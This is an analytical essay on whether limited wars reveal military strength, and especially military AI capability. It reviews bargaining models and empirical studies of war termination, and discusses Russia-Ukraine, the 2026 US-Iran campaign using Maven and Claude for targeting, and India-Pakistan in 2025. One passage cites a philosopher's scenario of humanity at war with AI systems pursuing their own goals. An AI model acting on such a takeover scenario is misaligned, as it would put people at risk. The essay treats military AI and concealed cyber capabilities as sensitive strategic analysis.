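Bas and Coe use the American nuclear monopoly as a test. President Truman knew that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb, but the United States did not go to war to stop it. Bas and Coe find some evidence that American leaders held back partly because they expected the Soviet project to take much longer than it did, with the first Soviet test coming in 1949. A state decides whether to attack based on the shift in power it expects, so if its forecast is wrong, it may fight over a breakthrough that never comes or fail to act before a real one.

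The larger danger therefore depends on what A believes about B's future AI, and B has private information about that. Outsiders can estimate the size of B's data centres from satellite images, but the images don't show which models run there or how quickly those models are improving. Even if a battle showed A exactly how good B's deployed systems were, A would still have to guess what B's next model could do and how soon B's forces could use it.

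## Does the record of past wars fit these models?

Wagner's case for costly-process models started from the fact that most wars end in an agreement. *Words of War* puts the share at two thirds of conflicts between states over the past two centuries. But an agreement does not show that the two sides settled because of what they learned. They may have settled because the fighting had destroyed much of what they could win, as in Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, or because one side had lost too much ground to hold out.

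To test directly whether governments learn from fighting, a researcher would have to know how each government rated its chances before and after each battle. Governments seldom put such estimates into numbers, and they have good reason to hide them from the enemy. Researchers can see the battles and some of the offers, but not these estimates, so most studies look for something that should follow if governments learn, such as peace becoming more likely as the war goes on, or a government being willing to settle after a run of defeats.

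### Do wars get easier to end?

If two sides are learning about a fixed balance of strength, the chance of a settlement in the next month should rise as the war goes on. Sánchez-Pagés looked for this rise in 94 colonial and imperial wars from 1817 to 1988, including the Boer wars and the Algerian war of independence. When he counted all endings together, the chance that a war would end did not change over time. He then separated endings by agreement from endings without one. His estimates imply that the odds of an agreement rose by about 1.2 percent with each month of fighting, which would double them in just under five years. The odds of an ending without agreement showed no clear change.

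Sánchez-Pagés expected this result if the two sides were using the fighting to bargain. But a colonial power also grows tired of paying for a war, which would make an agreement more likely over time even if neither side learned anything about the other's strength. He also acknowledges that how a war ended is an imperfect measure of how much the two sides bargained, because sides that bargained hard and failed would count as having fought a purely military contest.

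Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, used battles instead of months. His data come from US Army records of 379 battles between 35 pairs of opponents, from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to Lebanon in 1982. He measured information by the number of days a pair had spent in battle, and fitted a flexible curve to avoid assuming its shape.

The shape matters because two accounts of learning predict different curves for the chance that a battle is the last one. If beliefs about who would win are converging, as in Smith and Stam's model, that chance should keep rising. If fighting mainly screens out opponents who were bluffing, it should rise at first and then fall, because the remaining opponents would fight even if nobody had private information.

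Ramsay found that the chance that the two sides would stop fighting rose over the first 30 to 40 days of battle and then fell for a long time. After 250 to 300 days, it was lower than after the first battle. It rose again only in the longest wars, probably because one side was exhausted. He concluded that the evidence supports screening better than converging beliefs, and that long wars need a different explanation from short ones.

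Ramsay's data have serious gaps. They cover mostly Western powers and Israel, and they leave out naval battles, so the Russo-Japanese War ends at Mukden in March 1905 instead of at Tsushima in May. He treats the last recorded battle between two states as the end of their war, so Britain's war with Japan ends in Malaya in 1941. He got similar results when he recoded the most doubtful endings.

A falling curve also does not show that any particular war became harder to end. Suppose half of all wars have a 20 percent chance of ending each month and the other half have a 2 percent chance. In the first month, 11 percent of the wars end. After a year, almost all the remaining wars are those with a 2 percent chance, and only about 3.5 percent end each month, although no war's chance of ending has changed. Ramsay's screening account relies on this kind of sorting among opponents, but wars might also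 differ in how much each battle reveals. When he gave each war and each decade its own baseline, the curve kept its shape, but the estimate was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.11).

Two other studies support part of the theory. Slantchev's *How Initiators End Their Wars* (2004) compares 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 and finds that wars beginning with greater uncertainty tended to last longer. It compares whole wars, so it cannot show what happened from one battle to the next. In *Logics of War* (2013), Weisiger combines statistics with nine case studies. He finds that leaders who go to war expecting an easy victory usually learn of their mistake quickly and with fairly few casualties. He traces the rare, very destructive wars to deep mistrust of the opponent's intentions.

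Very unequal wars are a problem for any explanation that relies on uncertainty about strength. Ramos-Mercado, in *Reasons for Peace*, calculates that in about a quarter of wars one side faced an opponent with ten times its military capacity. Argentina almost certainly knew in 1982 that Britain was stronger. But the strong side may be unsure of the weak side's resolve. Slantchev also showed how a state that expects to lose a fight to the finish can gain from a short war. Ramos-Mercado's own explanation is that a few governments really will not compromise, and that others fight on so that their opponents will mistake them for one of these.

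### Do battle results bring a settlement?

*Learning from the Battlefield* (Weisiger 2016) tests the models more closely by checking whether governments respond to what happens in the fighting. It dates each country's battle deaths in every war between states in the Correlates of War project, a standard catalogue of wars. Settlement was more likely after more extensive fighting, and countries were more likely to make concessions when their battlefield results had worsened. Short bursts of intense fighting did not make settlement more likely.

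Ramsay also found little sign that a single shock ends a war. The most surprising battles in his data appeared to raise the chance that the war would end from about 8 to 25 percent, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. He suggests that leaders may attribute one surprising result to luck when they have many others to consider.

Weisiger's measure cannot fully separate learning from exhaustion, since a country that has lost many soldiers has both more evidence and more reason to stop. He also found that learning sometimes takes the form of a change of leader, especially in autocracies. New leaders with no political ties to the leader in power when the war began are more likely to take office when the war is going badly, and more likely to end it. A state can therefore lower its demands without any individual changing their mind. The models leave this out because they treat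 each state as a single player.

Min's data allow a day-by-day test of these models. For *Words of War*, he used more than 350 sources to find 189 periods of negotiation in 92 wars between 1823 and 2003. For each day of war, he calculated the recent imbalance, which is the difference between the two sides' victory counts over the previous 60 days, regardless of which side was ahead. He then estimated how this imbalance affected the rate at which talks began and the rate at which they ended the war.

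| | Before 1945 | After 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Days of war with talks | 11% | 28% |
| Periods of talks that outsiders brought about | 23% | 67% |
| Change in the rate at which talks begin, for each extra victory in the lead | +15% (7% to 24%) | +9% (−12% to +35%) |
| Change in the rate at which talks end the war, for each extra victory in the lead | +27% (11% to 45%) | +122% (18% to 316%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. Before 1945, a recent lead of three victories roughly doubled the estimated rate at which talks led to a settlement. After 1945, the effect on settlements seems to be larger, though the estimate is very imprecise. The lead no longer has a clear effect on whether talks begin. Min attributes the change to the growth of the United Nations and other institutions that press governments to negotiate regardless of events on the battlefield.

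Min found that a side's lead over the whole war had no clear effect on whether talks began or succeeded, once he took the previous 60 days into account. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest learning model, in which only the lead over the whole war matters. We would expect this result if evidence goes out of date because armies change as they fight, but it would also happen if governments overreacted to the latest news.

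The results also do not show that governments settle while the outcome is still in doubt, as the principle of convergence allows. A clear trend might end a war because both sides have learned from it who is stronger, or because the losing side expects to be overrun soon. But in Ramsay's data, which separate the side that started the war from its opponent, each extra victory for the initiator lowered the chance that a battle was the last by about one percentage point, from an average of 9 percent. Initiators seem to keep fighting when they are winning and settle when they are not.

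Min's measure of the battlefield is also crude. It weights every battle equally, and about 47 percent of the battles come from the two world wars, while only 50 come from a dozen years of fighting in Vietnam. He counts Kiev in 1941 as a German victory because the Germans took the city, although the time they spent there let Stalin prepare the defence of Moscow.

### Do offers improve steadily?

In most of the models with offers, A makes an offer every round and raises it as B holds out. In real wars, however, Min found that governments held talks on 17 percent of days, and about a quarter of the periods of talks ended the war. Fearon regards long fighting without serious offers as typical of both interstate and civil wars, which fits his ratchet model better than it fits gradual convergence. Min recorded when governments talked but not what they proposed, so we can't tell from his data whether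 their terms improved once talks had begun.

Min suggests that governments avoid asking for talks because asking may make them look weak and encourage the enemy to fight harder. Outside pressure removes some of this risk, but it also brings in governments that don't want to settle. Talks that the two sides sought themselves ended the war 34 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for talks that outsiders pressed on them. This gap might exist because mediators choose the most difficult wars, but Min points out that half of the 151 recorded mediation attempts after 1945 came in the first third of the war, when it was hardly clear which wars would be difficult.

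Ramsay, by contrast, found that earlier talks or mediation made no difference to whether a battle was the war's last. He recorded only whether any had taken place, which he considered a poor measure of diplomacy.

The models also assume that when talks fail, the war continues from where it left off. Min tested this by comparing the 60 days before each failed period of talks with the 60 days after it. The trend of the fighting usually shifted towards the defender, the side originally attacked, by about a quarter of a victory on average. The first failed talks of a war accounted for much of the effect. When he inserted imaginary talks at random dates, he found no such shift. He attributes the shift to the pause in fighting, which gives the defender time to mobilise forces that it could not use at the start.

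If Min is right, a government may propose talks to increase its capability, and its opponent may refuse them to prevent that. During the Falklands War of 1982, Margaret Thatcher resisted negotiations because she thought Argentina would drag them out until Britain could no longer easily use force. Refusals like hers reveal little about how a government rates its chances of winning.

### What leaders told each other

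For some older wars, historians can read what leaders said in private. Sánchez-Pagés describes how Goemans used such records to track how several governments estimated relative strength during the First World War. Governments lowered their estimates after setbacks and raised both their estimates and their demands after successes. The records also show that German leaders planned the attack on Verdun to change France's view of its own strength, rather than to defeat France outright. This is unusually direct evidence for the learning models, because it shows leaders revising their beliefs and trying to influence the enemy's.

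The evidence in Dan Reiter's *How Wars End* (2009) fits these models less well. Reiter studied more than twenty decisions about whether to fight on or seek peace, in wars that included the American Civil War, the two world wars and Korea. Governments often failed to lower their aims after bad news. Britain, for example, refused to seek terms after the fall of France in 1940, although it had just seen strong evidence of German strength. Reiter's explanation is that a government may hold out for total victory if it expects the enemy to break any settlement.

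The learning models can be partly defended here, because British leaders hoped for American help and believed that their air force and navy could prevent an invasion. The defeat in France was therefore weaker evidence about Britain's own chances than it might appear. Case studies also have limits. Many of the decisions Reiter studies come from a few very large wars, and a minister who tells the cabinet that the war is going well may be trying to persuade colleagues.

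### Russia and Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine began with the kind of misjudgement that fighting ought to correct. On 24 February 2022 Russia sent armoured columns towards Kyiv and landed airborne troops at an airport just outside the city, apparently expecting the government to fall within days. Some American officials also thought Kyiv might fall that quickly. Foreign observers could count Ukraine's tanks but could not tell how well its soldiers would fight or whether its president would stay. By early April, Russia had withdrawn from around Kyiv and the rest of northern Ukraine.

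The two governments had already been negotiating since 28 February. On 29 March in Istanbul, Ukraine proposed to become permanently neutral if a group of states guaranteed its security. The two countries would discuss the status of Crimea, which Russia had seized in 2014, for up to 15 years. Russia had said at the start that it would "demilitarise" and "denazify" Ukraine, which many people took to mean replacing its government. After failing on the battlefield for a month, Russia was discussing terms that would leave that government in place, much as the learning models predict.

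The talks broke down that spring. The delegations disagreed about how large an army Ukraine could keep and about how the guarantee would work. Russia, which was to be one of the guarantors, wanted the guarantors to act only if they all agreed, which would have let it veto help for Ukraine against a Russian attack. Western governments had not promised to fight for Ukraine. The discovery of murdered civilians in Bucha hardened Ukrainian opinion, and the victory around Kyiv gave Ukraine reason to expect better terms later.

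In September 2022 Ukraine retook most of the Kharkiv region, and that autumn it insisted on recovering all its territory, including Crimea. On the informational reading, it had learned that it was stronger than it thought and raised its demands accordingly. Russia's behaviour fits this reading less well. After its defeat at Kharkiv, Russia called up 300,000 reservists and declared that it had annexed four Ukrainian regions, including land it did not hold. One could reply that the defeat had tested only the army Russia had already sent, and that Russian leaders still expected much more from the one they could raise. But a leader who fears losing power after a defeat may also have reason to raise the stakes. Small Wars Journal (2025) explains the stalemate partly by such domestic incentives, alongside poor information at the start, changing war aims and promises that lack credibility.

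Later battles seem to have settled less. Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023 failed to break through the Russian lines, and the front then moved slowly. The war was still going on in July 2026, when OBrien (2026) considered possible endings in *Scenarios For Ending The Russo-Ukraine War*. Both governments could see where the front was, but they were less able to judge how long Western countries would keep supplying Ukraine or how many losses Russia would accept.

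According to a University of Rochester summary, Goemans and a co-author argue that by fighting, states learn about political will and the reliability of allies, among other things. But a battle in eastern Ukraine is weak evidence about who will win an American election. New drones and countermeasures also made earlier results a poorer guide to later ones. On this reading, years of fighting failed to bring agreement because the battles revealed little about what the two sides still disagreed on.

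The commitment reading is that agreement about strength would not have been enough. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances from Russia and other states that they would respect its borders. Ceasefires signed in Minsk in 2014 and 2015 did not hold. When Russia called for new talks in October 2022, Ukraine refused because it expected Russia to use a pause to conscript soldiers and replace its supplies. According to *Words of War*, Russian sources later confirmed this intention. Russia also had reason to worry that Western weapons and training would make Ukraine stronger after a ceasefire.

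The two readings can explain the same demand differently. In June 2024 Russia demanded, as a condition of peace, that Ukraine give up the parts of the four regions it still held, including several fortified cities in Donetsk. The two sides may have disagreed about strength, with Russia expecting to capture those cities anyway and Ukraine expecting to hold them. But even if both had expected Russia to take the cities eventually, Ukraine would have had reason to refuse, because handing them over would make another attack easier. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939.

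The talks of spring 2022 give some support to the commitment reading. The delegations came closer to agreeing on neutrality than on who would enforce the deal. If uncertainty about strength had been the main obstacle, they should have had most trouble deciding how much each side would concede. Private information may also have played a role, because only the guarantors knew whether they would fight for Ukraine. Ukraine also had to judge whether Russia would be satisfied with some territory or wanted to control the whole country. As in Spaniel and Bils's model, it could not tell which from Russia's willingness to keep fighting.

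## Would a limited clash show how strong a side's military AI is?

More than four years of war left Russia and Ukraine disagreeing about much that mattered, but a clash of a few days can still test one part of a side's strength, such as its AI, if it meets three conditions. The results must depend on whether B's AI is strong or weak. Both sides must be able to see them, because A could not trust a success rate that only B knew. The clash must also resemble the larger war the two sides are bargaining over, since A wants to know who would win that war.

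### Eighty strikes

Suppose B uses AI to find targets and plan strikes. If the AI is weak, 80 percent of the strikes succeed, and if it is strong, 90 percent do. A sees every result and starts at even odds. Using likelihood ratios as before, A multiplies its odds that the AI is strong by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, after each success and by 0.1/0.2, or one half, after each failure. Strong AI averages 72 successes and 8 failures in 80 strikes, which brings the odds to

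1.125^72 × 0.5^8 ≈ 19,

or 19 to 1. A is then 95 percent sure that the AI is strong.

Each failure changes the odds much more than a success does, and there are so few failures that luck matters a lot. With 11 failures instead of 8, the odds that the AI is strong would be less than 2 to 1. A strong AI has about a one in six chance of failing at least 11 times. If A began by thinking the AI was 75 percent likely to be weak, A would need about 110 strikes on average to reach 19 to 1. If A began at even odds but misread one result in ten, it would need about 160.

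| Success rate with weak AI | Success rate with strong AI | Strikes needed for odds of 19 to 1, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 2,300 |
| 80% | 85% | 350 |
| 80% | 90% | 80 |
| 80% | 95% | 31 |

A gain of two percentage points would give B 200 more hits in a campaign of 10,000 strikes, but A would need thousands of results to detect it. A short air campaign produces more than enough strikes to detect larger gains, so the number of engagements is seldom the main obstacle.

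### Why thousands of strikes may reveal little

A can see whether B's strikes succeed, but their success depends on munitions, pilots' training and intelligence as well as on AI. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B's AI is strong and, independently, an even chance that B has better munitions, and that either one is enough to raise the success rate to 90 percent. Once A is certain that the rate is 90 percent, it can rule out only the case in which B has neither. B's AI is strong in two of the three remaining cases, which are equally likely, so A's estimate of the chance that the AI is strong stays at two thirds however many strikes it watches. To learn more, A would need to see the same munitions used without the AI.

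In a bargain struck today, A may not care whether B's success comes from its AI or its munitions, because only B's overall chance of winning matters. But the source does matter if the AI is improving faster than everything else, or if B would run out of the munitions early in a larger war.

Failures are also hard to interpret. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, warns that as military AI systems become more complex, it gets harder to tell enemy interference from a fault in the system. If B's drones miss, an outsider may not know whether B's AI is poor or the defender's jamming is good.

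Strikes that rely on the same software, against the same defences, also tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent observations would be equally informative. For *n* strikes, the number is

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the correlation between the results of any two strikes. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With 13,000 strikes and a correlation of only 0.01, the answer is about 99. With a correlation of 0.05 it is 20. A huge campaign against one opponent may therefore teach A about as much as a much smaller set of strikes in varied conditions.

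Both sides may also hold back their best systems. Suppose that B, if its AI were strong, would do this half the time and would then perform no better than if its AI were weak. Even conclusive evidence of an 80 percent success rate would leave a one in three chance that B's AI is strong.

Finally, AI that works well against one defender may not work against another. Software that can recognise missile launchers in a desert may be unable to pick out warships among decoys. Suppose A is 95 percent sure that B's AI is strong against the first defender, but thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that this result applies to A's own forces. If it doesn't apply, A's estimate that the AI is strong returns to 50 percent. Overall, A then sees about a 73 percent chance that the AI would be strong in a war against A.

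### The war with Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, called the first day's strikes nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Within 38 days, American forces had hit more than 13,000 targets.

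Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) describes how planners used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and put together groups of strikes. The central system was Maven, Palantir software that merges data from many sources to identify possible targets. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) that Anthropic's language model Claude worked inside Maven.

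Outsiders learned most about speed. Cooper said in March that AI tools could do in seconds what had taken hours or days, DefenseScoop reported. Brennan cites another commander who credited AI with cutting the time to get a threat warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The number of targets hit gives these claims some support, though commanders have reasons to praise their own tools. A rival can now be fairly sure that the United States can hit about 340 targets a day for more than a month.

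How much of this was due to AI is much less clear. The campaign also had Israeli help, and an American general called the army's part the largest long-range precision fires campaign in its history, according to Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Finally Counts an Iran War Death*. A comparison with strikes planned without AI would help, but there may be hardly any such strikes. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes, but the Reuters report he links to is from March, when the total was lower.

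In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, he also reports no evidence that it made targeting more accurate. These findings count against claims that AI targeting had already proved precise, but they are weak evidence about the system that planners used against Iran, because the version of Maven used in Somalia was an early one.

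Outsiders also can't tell how many of the strikes achieved their purpose. In March, Cooper said American forces had destroyed 92 percent of the Iranian navy's largest vessels, The Jerusalem Post reported. Missiles are harder to count than ships. By November, American intelligence believed Iran still had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, at least half of its pre-war stock, according to Ben Ari (2026), in *The Intelligence Assessment That Contradicts the Statements About "Destruction"*. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* reports that officials admitted the exact number was hard to track. Iran also seems to have preserved key weapons factories, so some of the missiles may be new.

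By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had "mostly exhausted" their list of targets. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former American official, says that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. If he is right, the 80 or 90 percent in the arithmetic above measures the wrong thing. If hitting targets does not make the enemy give way, AI can raise the share of strikes that hit without raising B's chance of winning by much.

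The failures were no easier to interpret. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its own findings. Even the United States may not know how well its AI performed. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military cannot know whether its tools help unless it assesses the effects of its operations. If the Pentagon has not assessed the effects of its own strikes, a rival is unlikely to be able to do so from outside.

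Many people died in the fighting that provided this information. Iran's justice ministry had counted 3,519 dead by June, according to *Iran Announces the Number Killed in the US and Israeli Attack* (Samozhnev, 2026). In November an Iranian official put the combined death toll from this war and the shorter one of June 2025 at nearly 7,200 (Press TV, *623 children among nearly 7,200 killed in US-Israeli attacks on Iran*, 2026). Both counts come from Iranian officials, and Press TV belongs to the Iranian state. Turse reports an official count of 21 American dead by October, and almost 900 dead or wounded. The Pentagon had left one officer's death out of the total for six months.

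The war had cost the United States $48.3 billion by 13 November, not counting damage to American bases, according to ABC News' *Iran war costs surpass $48B as lawmakers demand unreleased estimates* (2026). An October estimate, cited from Reuters in DeCamp's *Pentagon Estimates the US Has Spent Over $47 Billion on Iran War* (2026), included $29 billion to replace munitions. A rival watching the war saw American strength, but also saw the United States use up weapons it would need in a larger war.

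The fighting was also hard to stop. A ceasefire began on 8 April, but Iran reported 38 deaths from renewed American strikes between 22 June and mid-July, according to Naharnet's *Iran says 38 killed, more than 400 injured in US strikes* (2026). It reported another 18 deaths from one night in September, four of them at a wedding, according to AlaaElDin and Singh's *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll* (2026). In late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in the region.

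The United States did not go to war to test Maven, so not all of these costs can be attributed to learning about AI, but they do indicate what a test on this scale can cost. The war may also have revealed more about American resolve than about American AI. President Trump and Vice President Vance both acknowledged that it had probably contributed to their party's losses in the November elections. An Iranian leader already convinced that the United States could strike thousands of targets could still conclude that it would tire of doing so.

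### Four days in May 2025

The clash between India and Pakistan was much shorter. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in the part of Kashmir that India controls. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir. More than 100 aircraft fought at long range that night, with each side staying in its own airspace. The two countries then exchanged drone, missile and air strikes until a ceasefire on 10 May.

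India and Pakistan disagreed about how many aircraft each had lost. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian jets, and later raised the figure to six. India at first confirmed no losses. On 31 May its most senior officer, General Anil Chauhan, acknowledged that India had lost aircraft, but rejected the figure of six and gave no number. American officials told Reuters that Pakistan had used Chinese-made J-10 fighters to shoot down at least two Indian jets, including a French-made Rafale. In August the head of India's air force said India had shot down five Pakistani fighters and one larger aircraft. Pakistan's defence minister denied that Pakistan had lost any and suggested that both countries open their inventories to independent inspectors, but no inspection followed.

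The disputed range of Indian losses is wide compared with the size of the battle. If about 70 Indian aircraft took part, as Reuters reported, two losses would be a rate of 3 percent and six would be 9 percent. Outsiders with a commercial interest also made it harder to establish what happened. French officials accused China of using its embassies to spread doubts about the Rafale after the battle.

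The clash did quickly reveal something about the range of Pakistan's Chinese-made PL-15 missiles. According to the same Reuters reporting, Indian pilots thought they were safe because they believed the missiles could reach only about 150 kilometres, but Pakistani officials said the one that hit the Rafale had flown about 200. A single hit from that distance is enough to rule out the shorter range. AI usually changes how often something works rather than whether it can work at all, which is why A needed some 80 strikes in the earlier example. A clash would reveal strong AI much faster if the AI did something that weaker AI could not do.

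Outsiders learned very little about AI itself. Both sides used large numbers of drones, including some designed to find targets for themselves, and an Indian general later said that the army had used AI to combine intelligence and assess threats. Pakistani officials credited their success partly to a network that passed data between aircraft, ground radars and other sensors. Outsiders could not tell whether this network relied on AI, or whether India lost its jets because of better software, a longer-range missile or its own mistaken intelligence. Chauhan said that India had corrected its tactical mistakes and was flying again within two days, so even the result of the first night may not reliably predict the result of a second battle.

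By the two governments' counts, the fighting killed about 70 people, most of them civilians. India had paid nearly 8 billion euros for 36 Rafales with their weapons and support, so each one it lost had cost more than 200 million euros. These losses are small beside those of the war with Iran, but the risk of escalation was greater in one respect, because both countries have nuclear weapons. On 10 May India struck an air base close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The same day, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the arsenal, although the defence minister then denied that any meeting had happened.

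Both governments told their publics they had won. The principle of convergence does not explain this ceasefire well, because each side kept its own account of the battle. Fear of a wider war and pressure from the United States probably did more to stop the fighting than anything the two sides learned about each other's strength.

### Can battle results replace measurement?

One reason to look at clashes is that the other ways to measure military AI seem poor. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that AI capability is unusually difficult to measure. He is discussing a war between humanity and AI systems with their own goals, but most of his reasons also apply to two states.

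Researchers often measure AI with benchmarks, such as multiple-choice tests, and there is no obvious way to turn a score into a chance of victory. People also can't work out what a system will do by inspecting it, because its strategies emerge from training and not from rules that a programmer wrote. AI systems may behave unexpectedly in settings unlike those where developers tested them, and they make decisions so fast that their effect on a battle is hard to predict. Much of the fighting might take place on computer networks, where there have been few conflicts to learn from, and there will be no combat record until the first war with AI. Goldstein's remaining reason is that weapons designed to kill people may not harm machines, but this matters less between two states, because both have people to protect.

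A defender of the learning models can reply that battles make most of this unnecessary. In the eighty-strike example, A only counted successes and failures, with no benchmark scores and no knowledge of how B's AI worked. Once states have used AI in several clashes, they will have the combat record that Goldstein says is missing.

Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, gives this reply some support. He argues that laboratory measures correlate poorly with combat effectiveness once the enemy uses countermeasures that no laboratory can reproduce. If he is right, a battle tests something that a benchmark misses.

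His main example also shows how incomplete a combat record can be. Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7 percent for the Lancet, a drone that circles over an area and dives into its target. Independent trackers had documented about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024. With that many strikes, chance would put the rate off by only a point or two. But Ruzic notes that military secrecy makes it hard to verify how often the drones fail. If the claimed rate came from 2,800 recorded strikes, and another 1,000 launches had failed unrecorded, the true rate would be 57 percent. The manufacturer also kept improving the Lancet, sometimes within weeks of a complaint from its operators, so the strikes did not all test the same weapon.

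The reply is weakest against Goldstein's point about unfamiliar settings. A government that distrusts benchmarks because they don't resemble war has the same reason to distrust results from Iran as a guide to a war over Taiwan. If it watches battles instead, it doesn't have to convert test scores into a chance of victory, but it does have to forecast one war from the results of another. That is probably easier, since both wars involve real weapons and an enemy who fights back. But it still takes judgement, and two governments may judge differently.

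Goldstein considers the objection that if AI is equally hard for both sides to measure, they might be equally unsure who would win, and two sides that share the same uncertainty can still settle. He answers that people and AI systems may analyse the same evidence in very different ways. Two human governments have more in common than people and AI systems do, so the objection is stronger between states, and a clash whose results both can see might bring their estimates closer even if neither understands the AI. But only B would know whether the system it used in the clash was its best.

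## Would a cyber operation show capability, and what would it use up?

A side may keep its best system out of a small clash because the other side could learn to counter it. A tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a cyber operation depends on a flaw in the target's software, or in the habits of the people who use it, and the target can repair a flaw it knows about. Political scientists use the term *clandestine capability* for a capability that loses much of its value once the opponent knows about it.

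*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) uses the example of an alleged American programme to disable North Korean missiles by cyber and electronic means. If North Korea learned which flaws the programme exploited, it could fix them, and the programme would then have little or no effect. If the United States merely announced that it could disable the missiles, North Korea would probably not believe it.

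### Ten points instead of thirty

In the dispute over a prize worth 100, suppose B has found a hidden way into the network that runs A's air defences. This gives B a 0.7 chance of winning a war that would cost each side 10. A doesn't know about it and puts B's chance at 0.4. If the two sides settle in the middle of the bargaining range, B gets 40. B would get 70 if A knew about the way in but could do nothing about it.

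To convince A, B has to show it the flaw. A then repairs what it can, and B's true chance of winning drops to 0.5. The two sides settle at 50, so B gains 10 points instead of 30.

Fighting while the flaw is still secret is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to B, more than it gets by staying silent or by proving its strength. A would concede up to 80 to avoid fighting such an opponent, but it doesn't know that it faces one, so B fights. Unlike the strong B in the earlier examples, this one has convincing proof of its strength, but showing it would let A repair the flaw. Showing the flaw beats fighting only if B's chance of winning stays above 0.6 after the repair, so A must be able to undo less than a third of B's advantage.

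A might offer 70 in return for seeing the flaw, but it would want to reopen the deal once it had repaired the flaw. Long described this problem in a podcast from the journal International Security (2021). A state that reveals secret capabilities to win a territorial dispute may face the same dispute two years later, when the flaws they relied on are gone. He thinks revealing capabilities is more useful in a long peacetime competition, where a state can keep what it gains. In a major war, he expects states to just use the capabilities they have.

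### When a state can afford to show what it has

Green and Long argued in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when the opponent's ability to counter it is in doubt. In the example, B loses little by showing A one way into the network if B has five others, or if A would need years to close that one.

Their main case is the American tracking of Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. The United States kept this ability secret in the 1960s because it had few other ways to get such good warning of a major war, and it expected the Soviet navy to counter the tracking easily once it knew. Then John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy gave the secret away. The Soviet Union built missiles with a much longer range and moved its submarines closer to home, where its own forces could protect them. The United States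 needed years to regain part of its tracking ability.

By the 1980s American officials were confident that the Soviet Union would struggle to build quiet submarines, whatever it knew about how the United States tracked them. Admirals began to talk openly about the tracking, including to Congress, to persuade Soviet leaders that they could not keep up. Until then, the United States had mainly kept secret how well the tracking worked. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst would already have inferred from official statements since 1970 that the submarines were targets.

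*Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), an exchange between David Allison and Stephen Herzog and Green and Long, includes Allison and Herzog's warning that the technology could spread. A rival that cannot block a method may still copy it, and so may states outside the dispute. If A copied B's method and this cut B's chance of winning to 0.5, B would lose as much as in the example, even though A had repaired nothing. Neither of the two conditions for revealing a capability covers this loss.

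Sometimes a state can show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. According to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviet Union know in the 1980s that US stealth aircraft were effective, while apparently feeding it false information about the technology. As late as 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, likewise suggests revealing what a weapon can do and withholding the technical details. This is harder with a cyber operation, because if A knows which network is at risk, it knows where to look for the flaw and may be able to disconnect the network. Holmes adds that forces may use a weapon badly if it is too secret for them to practise with. B's own estimate of 0.7 could therefore be too optimistic.

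### Looking weak on purpose

A strong side may even want its opponent to think it weak. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2009) presents a model to explain China's secret march into Korea. In the model, B makes a demand, and A either accepts it or goes to war. If A chooses war, it can first make extra preparations, which are worthwhile only against a strong B. B wants A to think it strong while they bargain, but if war comes, B would rather A thought it weak and skipped the extra preparation.

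Suppose a strong B wins with probability 0.7 if A is unprepared and 0.5 if A is prepared, while a weak B wins with probability 0.4 or 0.35. Preparing therefore raises A's chance of winning by 20 percentage points against a strong B and 5 against a weak one. If A needs an expected gain of more than 10 points to make preparing worthwhile, it prepares when it thinks the chance that B is strong is above one third. Suppose A initially thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak.

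A strong B can reveal its strength by demanding 70. In the model's solution, A accepts this demand two-thirds of the time. Otherwise A prepares and fights, and B gets 40, so B's average is ⅔ × 70 + ⅓ × 40 = 60. B can also demand 60, as a weak B does, and A accepts. The two demands are equally good for a strong B, and it demands 60 half the time.

Here the feint avoids a war. In other cases, a strong B would do better fighting even a prepared A than taking the modest share. The modest demand must then carry some risk of refusal, and B makes it partly in the hope that A will refuse and have to fight unprepared. The Americans were in roughly A's position when they began their "home by Christmas" offensive in Korea in November 1950, estimating that they faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese soldiers.

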